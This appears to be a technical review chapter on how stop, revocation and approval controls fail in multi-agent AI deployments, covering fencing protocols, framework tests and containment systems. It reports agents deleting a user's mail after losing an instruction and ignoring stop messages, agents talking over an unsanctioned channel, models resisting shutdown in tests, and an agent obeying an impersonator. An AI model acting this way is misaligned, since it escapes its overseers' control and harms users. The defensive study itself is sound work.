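A shared agent makes it harder to separate forbidden work from permitted work. Zhu and Wang start from a counterexample that fits the invoice deployment. A remote worker has authority from two roots, or original grants, one from the invoice department and one from payroll. While working for the invoice department, it queues a message and reserves a payment at the bank. The clerk then decides to end the invoice department's authority.

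The clerk's program cancels the task and receives a successful reply. It revokes the token that started the work and sees that the local process has exited. All three results are correct, but the queue still holds the message. When the worker reads the message, it can still turn the reservation into a payment.

Deleting the worker would prevent the payment but also stop its payroll work. Leaving the worker alone is unsafe because it could still pay the invoice under its payroll authority. The clerk needs confirmation that the invoice root can cause no further effects, whatever else the worker does. Zhu and Wang call this condition root-scoped quiescence, and their protocol establishes it in five steps.

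The authority **retires the root's current epoch** in its ledger, and from then on nobody can issue or extend permissions under that epoch. In the same step, the authority finalizes the lists of services to check and messages already sent between them under that epoch. Agents that already have permission can still use it at this point.

Every service that can cause an effect, such as the bank, installs a fence that refuses requests under the retired epoch. If a request reaches the bank after the epoch has closed but before the fence is in place, the bank may accept it, but must later issue a signed receipt showing that it accepted the request before the fence was in place. Each provider determines the order of events from its own log, so the protocol doesn't compare clocks or sequence numbers across providers.

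**The test must account for messages in transit.** As in termination detection, two services can both correctly report empty queues while a message is still in transit between them. Every message therefore has its own identifier, and the record must show that the recipient accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired. Identifiers are safer than totals because one lost message and one duplicate would leave a total unchanged.

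**The system must preserve independent work.** It records which sets of roots are enough to authorise each piece of work, so it can determine which work can move to another root. Suppose the invoice root is revoked. If the sets are {invoice} and {payroll}, either root is enough, and the work can move to payroll. The system must check the payroll authority again and can't enlarge the operation during the move. If the only set is {invoice, payroll}, the work needs both roots and must end. In the counterexample, the bank refuses the queued invoice payment unless payroll independently authorises it.

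Each provider signs a report on its fence, its remaining work and its messages, and a verifier combines the reports. The verifier returns "not quiescent" if there is evidence that something is still open, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory. It returns "quiescent" only when the reports cover the whole list and account for every message and request.

Zhu and Wang prove that, under their assumptions, the verifier never returns "quiescent" falsely. One assumption is that the list includes every route to an effect. They also prove that some services can never be certified. A service that can neither list its pending work nor install a fence looks the same from outside whether it holds a delayed payment or nothing at all, so the verdict has to remain "indeterminate".

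### Tests without a provider

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 scripted cases. In the central comparison, a worker process schedules an effect, the test program sends a cancellation, and the worker acknowledges it but attempts the effect anyway. Only the controls differ between the cases.

| Control | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted |
| Cancellation and a retired epoch | 1 | Accepted |
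| Cancellation, a retired epoch and a fence | 2 | Refused |

The worker had scheduled the same effect before any of the controls became active, so the comparison indicates that the fence caused the refusal. The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had loaded its data before the epoch closed. The remaining cases included missing reports, messages in transit and work that needed two roots.

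All 17 cases had the expected outcome, and a separately written checker confirmed every one. The researchers then altered the recorded traces in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the epoch had closed. They recalculated the cryptographic hashes each time, so the checker could detect the change only from inconsistencies in the events. It rejected all 44 altered traces.

The tests used no real providers. The effects were entries in a local file, and the services named in the cases were only labels. Zhu and Wang also chose the cases and their expected outcomes. The tests therefore show that the program follows the protocol's rules, including in some awkward sequences of events, but not that a bank or a mail service could supply the fences, lists and receipts the protocol needs.

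Santos-Grueiro found that real interfaces can lack such controls. GitHub's own interface can block a merge if the code has changed since it was reviewed. The GitHub MCP tool that agents use has no such option, and in a controlled run it merged a version other than the one reviewed. The messaging system NATS can report that no messages are stored or waiting even though work it has already handed out can still produce new ones.

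### Which parts of completion are monotone?

Sending the revocation needs no barrier, but certifying its completion does, because the authority must hear from every gateway that could still act.

Certification also requires a fixed roster of gateways. Both systems fix the roster before they start counting receipts, which makes the count monotone, like counting acknowledgements of a stop. But fixing the roster is itself a commitment. Hellerstein points out that declaring an input complete rules out whatever might still have arrived, even when the specification is monotone. An authority can fix the roster without consulting anyone if only it can admit gateways, but otherwise it needs the agreement of anyone else who can add them.

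Ameloot and colleagues proved that machines that don't use their own names can compute only monotone queries, even if they have a list of all participants. Similarly, a report that a revocation is complete needs to identify which gateway sent each receipt, since eight anonymous receipts might all have come from one gateway.

C5 is harder than C4 because it concerns something that did not happen. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that check rules across several machines. Once the records establish a violation, later events can't disprove it, as in deadlock detection, but a delayed report may contradict a claim that nothing happened.

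In their solution, every participant sends a final report for each period, stating how many events it has recorded up to a given time. If the payment gateway reports 40 events up to 10:05 and the monitor has all 40, an honest gateway cannot later report another event from before 10:05. Once the monitor has these reports from everyone on a complete list of participants, and all the events they count, a finding of "no forbidden payment before 10:05" is final. This requires at least one message per participant per period, even when nothing happens. Liu and colleagues' monitor achieves something similar by requiring a recorded outcome for every expected call. The live agent chose its calls as it went, so the expected calls could not be specified in advance, and the monitor could judge only the calls the agent had made.

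### Verdicts that can change and verdicts that cannot

A monitor with a deadline also needs to be able to report "unknown". Suppose it must report at 10:05 whether two payment gateways have together exceeded a limit of €10,000. One gateway reports payments of €6,000. The other either paid €5,000 and its report was lost, or paid nothing and sent no report. The monitor has the same evidence in both cases, so either "over the limit" or "within the limit" could be wrong. Kekatos and colleagues prove in general that if messages can be suppressed, no monitor of this kind can always give a correct and definite answer on time. In their experiments with a swarm of surveillance robots, a simple coordinator wrongly reported three times that all was well when evidence was missing, while their protocol never did.

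The report stays monotone if "indeterminate" means "not yet established", as ⊥ meant "no winner yet" in the election, because a later verdict of "complete" or "violated" can then add to it without contradicting it. If the clerk's software changes "indeterminate" to "failed" or "complete" after a minute, it commits to a verdict that later evidence may contradict.

Recording violations permanently also helps. Suppose B makes a payment after the revocation, and the payment gateway's receipt arrives a minute later. A monitor that then changed "violated" to "complete" would contradict its earlier answer. Liu and colleagues' monitor reports the stage and any violations separately, so the late receipt advances the stage to C4 but the violation stays on record. New evidence can only advance the stage or add violations.

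The opposite change, from "complete" to "violated", must be impossible too. The monitor prevents it partly by applying "complete" only to the observation period, so a later payment doesn't contradict the verdict. It also rejects any record that conflicts with an earlier one. If the bank first reports that a call caused no payment and later reports that it did, the monitor keeps the first report. The verdict therefore doesn't change, but it is correct only if the first report was accurate.

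Zhu and Wang's three verdicts don't cleanly separate provisional answers from final ones. "Not quiescent" may be provisional, because a task is still open, or final, because a provider accepted a forbidden request after its fence. A verdict can also change from "indeterminate" to "not quiescent" when the verifier discovers an open task, and change back when that task ends but another provider still hasn't reported. To make the report monotone, the designer would have to treat both of these verdicts as "not certified yet" and add a separate final verdict for a forbidden request accepted after a fence.

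A verdict of "quiescent" also has a weakness, since a later report can undo it. Zhu and Wang prove that the verdict doesn't depend on the order in which the providers' reports arrive. But copies that agree once they have the same evidence may still have given unsafe answers earlier, as Li and Lee showed for replicated objects. If a provider signs a second report that contradicts its first, the verdict changes from "quiescent" to "indeterminate". A certificate issued before the second report is final only if providers never contradict themselves, which the protocol has to assume.

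A monitor that always answered "indeterminate" would be monotone, on time and never wrong. Kekatos and colleagues rule out such a monitor by requiring the correct definite answer within a bounded time whenever no evidence is missing. Zhu and Wang guarantee a certificate eventually, but only if every provider recovers and every message is accounted for. If the payment gateway never reconnects, the clerk may therefore wait forever, unless B's permission was a lease. Zhu and Wang accept a lease's expiry as evidence if the authority can trust the clocks involved and the expiry also covers any work derived from the lease.

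## Tests of the stop and approval controls in agent frameworks

An agent framework is a library that runs agents' steps and provides controls to cancel a run, limit its duration, or pause it until a person approves an action. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks, and each framework failed at least one test.

### Six frameworks without a language model

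Khan replaced the language model with fixed code, because the controls belong to the framework and a model would only add randomness. Each test ran a small workflow in which a tool's effect was to write a log entry. Khan paused, cancelled or timed out the workflow and checked when the entry appeared and how many times. Khan defined what would count as a failure before each test. The results were the same in at least three computing environments.

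The tests are based on four promises: nothing covered by an approval happens while a person is deciding, a rejected action never happens, resuming a run repeats nothing, and no effect follows a report that the run has stopped. Khan infers these promises from the controls' names and documentation. The frameworks don't formally guarantee them.

| Framework and version | Parallel branch acts during an approval pause | Effect repeats on resume | Effect follows cancellation | Effect follows a timeout |
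|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 (Node) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No such pause | Not tested | Yes | No, but the report comes late |

For the Python frameworks, the cancellation column gives the result for tools that run on a separate thread. The Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program.

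### A branch that acts while another waits

Suppose B asks the clerk to approve payment of invoice 123 and, in the same step, emails the supplier that the money is on its way. The framework runs these as parallel branches, and the approval pauses only the payment. Even if the clerk rejects the payment, the supplier already has the email. All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action behaved this way. CrewAI asks for feedback only after a tool has run.

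The clerk could not stop the email by deciding faster. LangGraph starts every branch that is ready, and it returns control to the program that can pass on the clerk's decision only when the whole step ends, after the email has been sent. Khan tried five delays before the decision, from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs of each, and the parallel branch acted during the pause every time.

Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the approval took effect during the pause. None of the 331 actions due in later steps on parallel paths did, nor did any of the 363 actions that followed the approval on its own path.

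The approval therefore held back everything placed after it, and whether the frameworks failed depends on what the approval is supposed to hold back. If each action waits only for its own approval, and nobody can withdraw an approval, the rule is monotone and the branches need not coordinate. The company could place the email after the approval. Khan instead takes the pause to cover the whole run, and LangGraph's documentation does describe it as pausing "graph execution". Under that reading, a branch may act only if no other branch is waiting for approval. This condition is non-monotone because a parallel branch may be about to request approval, so the frameworks failed because they did not coordinate the branches.

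Khan argues that designers who want parallel branches have three options. They can make the other branches wait for the approval decision, let them act during the pause, or send every effect through a separate component that tracks approvals.

### Work that outlives a stop or a timeout

In the cancellation test, the caller learns that the run has been cancelled, but the tool's effect still happens afterwards because of how programming languages interrupt work. Asynchronous Python code has marked points where it waits and lets other code run, and a cancellation takes effect at the next one. Tools written this way stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. A tool that blocks a separate thread has no such points, so it runs to the end.

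Node, which runs JavaScript, has no equivalent way to interrupt its asynchronous operations, called promises, once they have started. Cancelling a run sets an abort signal, which has no effect on code that never checks it. As a result, the same tool logic that stopped in Python kept running in Node.

Khan isolated the cause in a test of Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows. Temporal delivers a cancellation to a tool only when the tool reports that it is still working. A tool that sent these reports stopped when Khan cancelled it, but an otherwise identical tool that sent none completed its effect after the caller had received the cancellation. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour, so it does not violate Temporal's guarantees.

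More coordination between agents would not fix these tools, because obeying a stop requires no coordination and the running code never checks for one. Reporting the cancellation to the caller is a separate problem, since "cancelled", like a revocation, is final only once the tool has finished or a fence blocks its effect.

Timeouts fail in the same way when a framework reports a timeout while the tool is still running. A caller that assumes the call failed and retries it may pay an invoice twice. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the tool finishes, so the tool does nothing after the report, but the caller waits past the deadline and the tool still acts. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids the problem by not allowing a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt.

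### Effects repeated on resume

LangGraph resumes a paused step by rerunning it from the beginning. If B emails a supplier and then asks for approval within the same step, the supplier gets a second email once the clerk approves. The three frameworks that passed this test keep the results of completed work and don't repeat it.

CALM does not address this failure, because in its model outputting a fact twice has the same effect as outputting it once, whereas paying an invoice twice doubles the cost. The remedy is to keep a record of completed actions, such as the gateway's list of paid invoices.

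Khan also reported an ordinary bug in LangGraph. In one mode, it saves a task's results and the workflow's next state in no fixed order. After a crash between the two saves, one machine repeated the task's effects and another did not. Code can have such a bug even when its specification passes every test for monotonicity.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that decides whether each effect may go ahead. A short wrapper around each tool (22 lines in Python) sends SoundGate the run's identifier and a key for the effect, such as "pay invoice 123". SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

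1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If it has already released this effect, refuse the repeat.
3. If someone has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan found in the six frameworks and still let approved actions through.

Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks on which models had tended to request several actions at once. A consequential action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs without SoundGate and in none of the runs with it. The runs without SoundGate ranged from 133 of 300 for GPT-4o to none for DeepSeek's model. These counts mostly reflect how often the models grouped their requests, because Khan's workflow placed the approval on one branch and the consequential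 action on another, and LangGraph's design determined the outcome once a model had grouped them.

In CALM's terms, SoundGate alone decides the order in which a run's approvals, stops and effects count. Different runs share no state, so separate copies of SoundGate can handle them without coordinating. A tool that can't reach SoundGate must refuse to act, which reduces availability. Khan also tested three copies that agree on every decision, so that the service survives a crash. Adding 10 milliseconds of network delay per round trip raised the median decision time from 0.3 to 21.5 milliseconds, an increase of about two round trips.

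SoundGate is still split in Fernandez's sense, so a payment it has just released can go out after the clerk cancels the run. If the tool crashes between the release and the payment, SoundGate blocks a second attempt and the invoice stays unpaid. SoundGate controls only wrapped tools. Khan showed that the operating system can block an unwrapped tool's network connections, so a forgotten wrapper causes a visible error instead of an unchecked action.

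In 20 legitimate customer-service tasks, SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent submitted, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. This delay doesn't include the time a person would take to approve a change, because the test program approved each one immediately.

### What the protocols promise

Frameworks often pass work to other programs through a protocol, and a stop then works only as far as the receiving program allows. Under the Model Context Protocol, senders should set a timeout for every request and cancel any request that exceeds it. They may extend the timeout when the server reports progress, but should keep a maximum. In the protocol's C# library, a cancellation triggers a token that lets the tool's code stop gracefully, and the Ruby library works in much the same way.

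For longer jobs, the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension lets a server return a task identifier that the client can use to check progress. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement and may end as "completed". The client may delete all its stored data about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation.

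The rules for creating a task are stricter. A server may not return the identifier until a lookup would find the task, even if it must wait for its copies of the data to agree. The extension therefore requires coordination to confirm that work exists, but not to confirm that it has ended. Its acknowledgement of a cancellation is monotone if it means only "request received". A program that displays it to the clerk as "stopped" is reporting something the server has not confirmed.

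Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes operations to list tasks and to cancel a task. An operator who wants to stop everything has to list the tasks and cancel them one by one, and will miss any task created after the list is made, just as the authority missed sub-agent E.

An A2A agent may also decline a request to cancel a task. The protocol's errors, as General Intelligence Systems reproduces them, include one for a task that is not in a cancellable state. If the agent supports cancellation, the client should expect no more updates about the task, according to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, "canceled" is a terminal state, and a client that tries to subscribe to a task in that state gets an error. But work on the task may continue after its status changes.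 Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, which documents one implementation, warns that the status "does not prove that an active worker has already stopped".

### What an operator can stop

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, surveyed the controls in newer versions of several frameworks, using official documentation and released code.

| System | What an operator can stop | Work already under way |
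|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | One task at a time | The agent attempts to cancel it, without a guarantee |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | A run or the whole runtime | Asynchronous tools stop; other tools and the current message finish |
| CrewAI 1.15.28 | Nothing directly; there are limits on time and iterations | Human review comes after the work |
| LangGraph 1.2.16 | One run or several | The run's worker stops, but a tool call may have started |
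| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 | A streamed run, immediately or after the current turn | Asynchronous tools stop at their next waiting point; others continue |
| Semantic Kernel 1.45.0 | A group of cooperating agents (experimental) or the runtime | Agents that have already received messages continue |

Most of these controls work only if the running code cooperates. The exceptions kill a whole process, as AutoGen does with the programs that execute code. Several frameworks can also check a tool call before it starts, but they run the check inside their own process instead of where the call takes effect. In CrewAI, some errors in the checking code let the call go ahead.

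None of the controls finds the agents that have already used a faulty result. For example, if agent A copies a supplier's bank details wrongly into a shared file and agent B reads the file before anyone notices, cancelling A does not stop B from paying the wrong account.

### Tracing a faulty result

Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues built, records which agents read which outputs. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock uses this record to find every agent and pending action that the output has reached. Its default response, full quarantine, pauses those agents and blocks their actions. In a more selective response, the optimised cut, Airlock looks for the least disruptive set of blocks that keeps the faulty data from reaching protected effects. For example, it might withdraw an agent's permission to pay but let the agent continue to answer questions.

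In CALM's terms, "B has read the faulty file" is final, but "D has not read it" is only provisional. The optimised cut can therefore impose temporary blocks early, but it lifts them only after a barrier, when every site involved has confirmed its blocks and the controller has received each site's log up to its confirmation. Zhan and colleagues prove that once the barrier is complete, no faulty data leads to a protected effect, provided the alert names the true source and all effects pass through Airlock's gateways. In their main tests, the barrier took a median of 0.18 seconds to complete.

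The tests compared Airlock with existing controls on workflows of seven agents across three sites on two computers. The agents followed fixed scripts, and each run contained a planted fault. The test program raised an alert that correctly named the faulty output, either soon after the output appeared or after other agents had begun to read it. A run counted as clean if no faulty data led to a protected effect after the alert. The researchers also measured how much of the healthy work at risk finished without being redone.

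| Control | Clean runs with faulty content | Median healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier saved state | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Returning LangGraph to an earlier state eventually completed the healthy work but repeated 25 external actions. The difference between Airlock's two responses, quarantine and the optimised cut, was not statistically significant in matched runs. It became clear only when faulty agents kept creating more tasks. In ten such runs, quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work and the optimised cut kept all of it.

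Zhan and colleagues also tested Airlock with language models that controlled real lamps and announcements in an office with four rooms. They corrupted one calendar booking, and the model that read it adopted the error in every faulted run. After the alert, agents sent wrong lamp commands and announcements when there was no containment, but sent none under either Airlock response. The researchers checked this against the lamps' history across 161 runs. All 1,870 lamp changes matched a command that Airlock had allowed, and none of the 704 commands it had held reached a lamp.

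Airlock failed to keep up in a stress test with 63 agents because log entries reached its controller tens of seconds late. In all 22 runs, it correctly avoided declaring that the fault was contained, but only one run was clean after the alert.

### From test failures to production use

The framework tests show that these failures can happen, but not how often. On ten tasks that Khan wrote, GPT-4o requested a consequential action together with a harmless one in 14% of the runs that included the consequential action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. Khan then examined 431 tool-calling turns on a customer-service benchmark written by others. Of these, 71 included a consequential action, and none combined it with a harmless lookup. But on five tasks that Khan chose, each calling for two independent actions such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all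 500 runs. The frequency in production therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and newer models may behave differently.

Public bug reports can't supply the missing rate because nobody knows how many runs went well. Khan found 13 reports of related failures across three projects: five about parallel approvals, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. None described an action that took effect while a person was deciding. An operator might not notice such an action, or might blame the tool, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

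Airlock's comparison depended on accurate alerts, which a real deployment may not have. In a separate test, the alert named only a later symptom of the fault, and Airlock started from that symptom. Across three versions of its method, 27 of 36 runs were clean.

Neither set of tests covers closed commercial platforms or the controls that companies add themselves. Those controls can leave one company better protected than another that uses the same framework. For example, a payment gateway that refuses requests from cancelled runs would stop a leftover thread from paying an invoice, whichever framework started the thread.

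## Where deployed agent systems break CALM's assumptions

CALM's guarantees depend on the participants' behavior as well as the specification. Participants must keep the information they receive. Whoever confirms a stop must know which agents exist and how they can reach one another. Agents must follow their programs, and every effect must pass through a gateway that checks it. Deployed agents can violate each of these assumptions.

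Some violations come from an inaccurate specification, such as one that treats a growing roster as fixed. The designer can correct the specification and apply the theorem again, although the operation may then turn out to be non-monotone. Other violations occur when a participant gives outputs that the specification doesn't permit. The theorem's guarantee then no longer holds, and even a monotone operation can fail.

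### An instruction lost from the context

The theorem compares a set of facts J with a larger set J' that contains all of J, but a language-model agent may not keep everything it receives. Its model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent's software replaces older text with a summary. This process, called compaction, can drop an instruction.

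Compaction apparently made an agent lose a user's instruction in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a person's mail and calendar, on a Mac mini. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she reported that the agent lost the instruction and started deleting mail.

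Willison also describes a screenshot of the chat, in which Yue asked at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes there.

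The press accounts rely on Yue's posts and differ in detail. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports two orders to stop, although the screenshot has three. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. A conference speaker quoted by Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The posts Willison reproduced don't give a number. Yue also supplied the explanation that compaction removed the instruction, and outsiders can't confirm it without a log of the text the model received.

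An agent that forgets a message is in the same position as one that never received it. This does not harm a monotone answer. If an agent reports a deadlock and then forgets the evidence, the deadlock is still real. Forgetting is harmful when an agent acts because it has no record of a restriction. The danger from a late revocation ends when the revocation arrives, but it can return if the agent forgets the revocation.

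Yue had told the agent to delete mail only after she approved. This was the safer form of instruction, because a lost approval would only have delayed the work. But the rule requiring approval was itself a message in the chat, and once the agent lost that message, it no longer had an instruction to wait.

Compaction can also make an acknowledgement misleading. Suppose the clerk tells B to stop paying one supplier but keep paying the others. B acknowledges the instruction, and two hours later compaction removes the instruction from B's context. The authority still has B's acknowledgement, but B may now pay that supplier.

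One fix is to store lasting instructions outside the conversation. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenClaw has a memory file whose contents survive compaction, and the agent told Yue afterwards that it would record her request as a permanent rule. Storing the rule there keeps it from being lost, but the model still has to follow it. A stronger fix is to give the agent a credential that lets it read mail but not delete it. The mail service then enforces the restriction even if the instruction is no longer in the agent's context.

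### Stop messages that the software didn't recognise

Yue's stop messages probably failed for a different reason. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a plain "stop" command built in. The software recognises certain phrases and aborts the task itself, so this kind of stop doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Within days of the incident, OpenClaw (2026) extended its list of stop phrases in a test version. It added "stop openclaw", the exact phrase "do not do that", and stop words in several other languages, and it began to accept punctuation after a phrase. The list now also includes "stop don't do anything", so all three of Yue's commands would trigger an abort today. The additions suggest that the earlier version treated at least two of those commands as ordinary chat, which the model could misread or ignore.

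A decision to halt on receiving a stop is monotone, but only if the software recognises the message as a stop. Here the designers had listed fewer stop messages than a frightened user would type, and a longer list comes closer to covering what users mean. Even then, a phrase counts only if it is the whole message, so "Stop, you're deleting my mail" would not match. Looser matching would catch it, but might also halt the agent when a user writes "stop the newsletter". A stop button that sends a fixed command avoids the ambiguity.

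### Old copies with old permissions

An agent restored from a saved copy can lose much more than one instruction. Suppose B may spend €10,000 in total, and the company saves a copy of B after it has spent €2,000. B then spends another €7,000, and the authority revokes its permission to pay foreign suppliers. When an update to B goes wrong, the company restores the saved copy. According to the copy's records, B has €8,000 left and may still pay foreign suppliers. If the payment gateway relies on those records, B can make payments that the authority has forbidden and bring its total spending to €17,000.

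*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that edit their own code, split into several versions and sometimes return to an earlier one. Its protocol separates an agent's content from its authority. Each version put into service is a new "generation", whose identifier depends on its content, its parent and a serial number that is never reused. A restored copy may match the old version byte for byte, but it gets a new number, so the old version's permissions don't apply to it.

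A ledger outside the agents records every revocation and every amount spent. It enforces the rule

amount already spent + amounts that active versions may still spend ≤ original grant.

B has spent €9,000, so its restored version can receive at most €1,000. The ledger also retires the old version and activates the new one in a single step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both versions able to pay.

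Restoring an old copy breaks CALM's assumptions if that copy holds the only record of what the agent may do. The ledger avoids this problem because records are added to it but never removed. Zhu and Wang's proofs rely on this as one of their ten assumptions, but someone still has to ensure that it holds. If the company restored the ledger itself from an old backup, any permissions revoked since that backup would return.

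The evidence for this risk comes from scenarios that Zhu and Wang constructed, not from a documented incident. They tested their program on 32 scripted decisions, each through two command interfaces, and all 64 results were as expected. A separate checker rejected all 28 records they had falsified. They then repeated the 32 decisions with one modified agent from each of two public self-modifying systems. These tests show that the program follows the protocol's rules, but the prototype doesn't verify who is sending it commands, which a real deployment would have to do.

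Ordinary software updates could create a similar risk. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), version 2026.9.2 resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart. This is useful after a power cut, but someone who ends a process by hand, as Yue did, may leave no record that distinguishes a deliberate stop from a crash. If the stopped task counts as eligible, it could start again. Recording the stop as a closed epoch before ending the process would prevent this, provided the software checks the epoch before resuming any task.

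### Agents that appear during a stop

An agent can obey a stop without knowing which other agents exist, but confirming that all agents have stopped requires a list of them. Sharma and Shah note that agents can change the structure of a running system, so in deployed systems the list can change while the authority is using it. They add that conventional logs may record every call without showing which calls belonged to a particular delegation. An operator with complete logs might therefore be unable to work out which sub-agents a stop should reach.

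When a user stops a parent run, OpenClaw cancels its children and their descendants, and keeps certain queued sub-agents from starting while it does so. It doesn't cancel unrelated work, so this suits ending one task but would not be enough to stop everything.

The software must also determine which sub-agents are still running. A sub-agent normally leaves a record when it ends, but a crash can prevent this. To avoid waiting forever for dead sub-agents, OpenClaw doesn't treat a missing end record as permanent proof that a sub-agent is running. If it can verify that a process currently owns the run, it keeps counting the run however old it is. But failing to find an owner doesn't prove that a sub-agent has ended, so the roster could in principle omit one that is still running, which could lead to a false confirmation. This risk is inferred from the design, not from a reported failure.

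Zhu and Wang reduce the need for a roster. Every version of an agent has a fixed list of its ancestors. Let A(g) be the set that contains version g and all its ancestors, so that

A(g) = A(parent of g) ∪ {g}.

The authority keeps a set, Cut, of versions whose authority it has revoked, and never removes anything from it. A gateway refuses any new request from g if A(g) and Cut share a member.

Suppose B1 splits into B2 and B3, and B4 later replaces B3 and loses contact. The authority then adds B1 to Cut. When B4 reconnects and asks to make a payment, the gateway finds B1 among B4's ancestors and refuses, so nobody has to find or message B4. Cascading revocation is simple here because each version has exactly one parent. The protocol doesn't allow two versions to merge and combine their authority.

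The gateway must check Cut in the same step as it accepts the payment, and refuse the payment if it can't reach the ledger.

Zhu and Wang point out that safety doesn't require finding every descendant, but claiming that all of them have ended does. When the roster changes, a more faithful specification therefore has the authority promise only that no descendant of B1 will cause new effects through the gateways.

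### Channels that nobody listed

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI agents believed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

A message on an unlisted channel can't undo a monotone stop, because a halted agent keeps the stop it received. Such a message can still invalidate a confirmation that work has ended, since Dijkstra and Scholten's signals and Chandy and Lamport's markers account for messages in transit only on the channels they cover. A message on any other channel can wake an agent after the confirmation.

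Unlisted channels can also let agents combine permissions that their designer meant to keep apart. Suppose agent A can read salary records but can't send mail outside the company, and agent B can send that mail but can't read the records. If A can pass text to B, together they can send the salaries to a stranger. Zhu and Wang respond by checking the whole effect at the gateway, including where the data came from and where it is going, instead of checking each permission separately. The gateway then needs a record of the data's origin, which it may not have if the data reached B through an unmonitored channel.

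Any confirmation that depends on all channels being empty is unreliable if there is a channel nobody has discovered, because the designer can't add that channel to the specification. A fence at the payment gateway still works, because it blocks a retired agent's payment no matter who prompted it.

### Agents that don't comply

Hellerstein's model assumes that each participant follows its program. A language model can fail to follow its instructions, even when its outputs are deterministic. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), recounts tests in which some models failed to comply with shutdown.

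A fence outside the agent doesn't rely on the agent's compliance because a model can't act by itself. To send an email, a model produces text requesting one, and a separate program that holds the mail account's password reads the request and sends the email. Perez points out that this program is conventional software, so an operator can stop it by conventional means such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. If the payment gateway has retired B's epoch, it refuses B's request whether B misunderstood, forgot or deliberately ignored the stop.

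The fence has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. If B could edit the gateway's settings or issue itself a token under the new epoch, the company would be relying on B's compliance again. The operator also needs to control the program's permissions, because the model might ignore a stop that is only another sentence in its instructions.

Agents can also obey the wrong person. Perez describes a documented case in which a stranger changed a display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrator privileges. The agent's decision to halt on receiving a stop was monotone, but the stop was not genuine. The designer should specify who may issue a stop, and the software should verify the sender before treating the message as a stop. An agent that accepts stops from anyone is easy to halt in an emergency, but anyone can also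 disrupt it.

If an agent doesn't comply, the CALM theorem no longer applies to any operation that depends on that agent's behaviour, but it still applies to operations that gateways carry out, as long as the gateways follow their programs.

### Six places to halt an agent

A fence protects only the effects that pass through it. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent and finds that each halt is incomplete.

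| Site | What a halt does | What it leaves | Who usually controls the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Stops new output | Other software may still carry out earlier instructions | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Cuts off a tool | The agent's program may retry or use another tool | The company that deploys the agent |
| The program's server | Shuts down the agent's program | Someone or something may start the program elsewhere | Deploying company or cloud operator |
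| The model's servers | Stop the model from answering | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| Computing hardware | Withholds access to processors | Export controls cover acquiring chips, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | Cuts electricity to the equipment | Effects elsewhere remain, and logs may be damaged | Utility or data centre |

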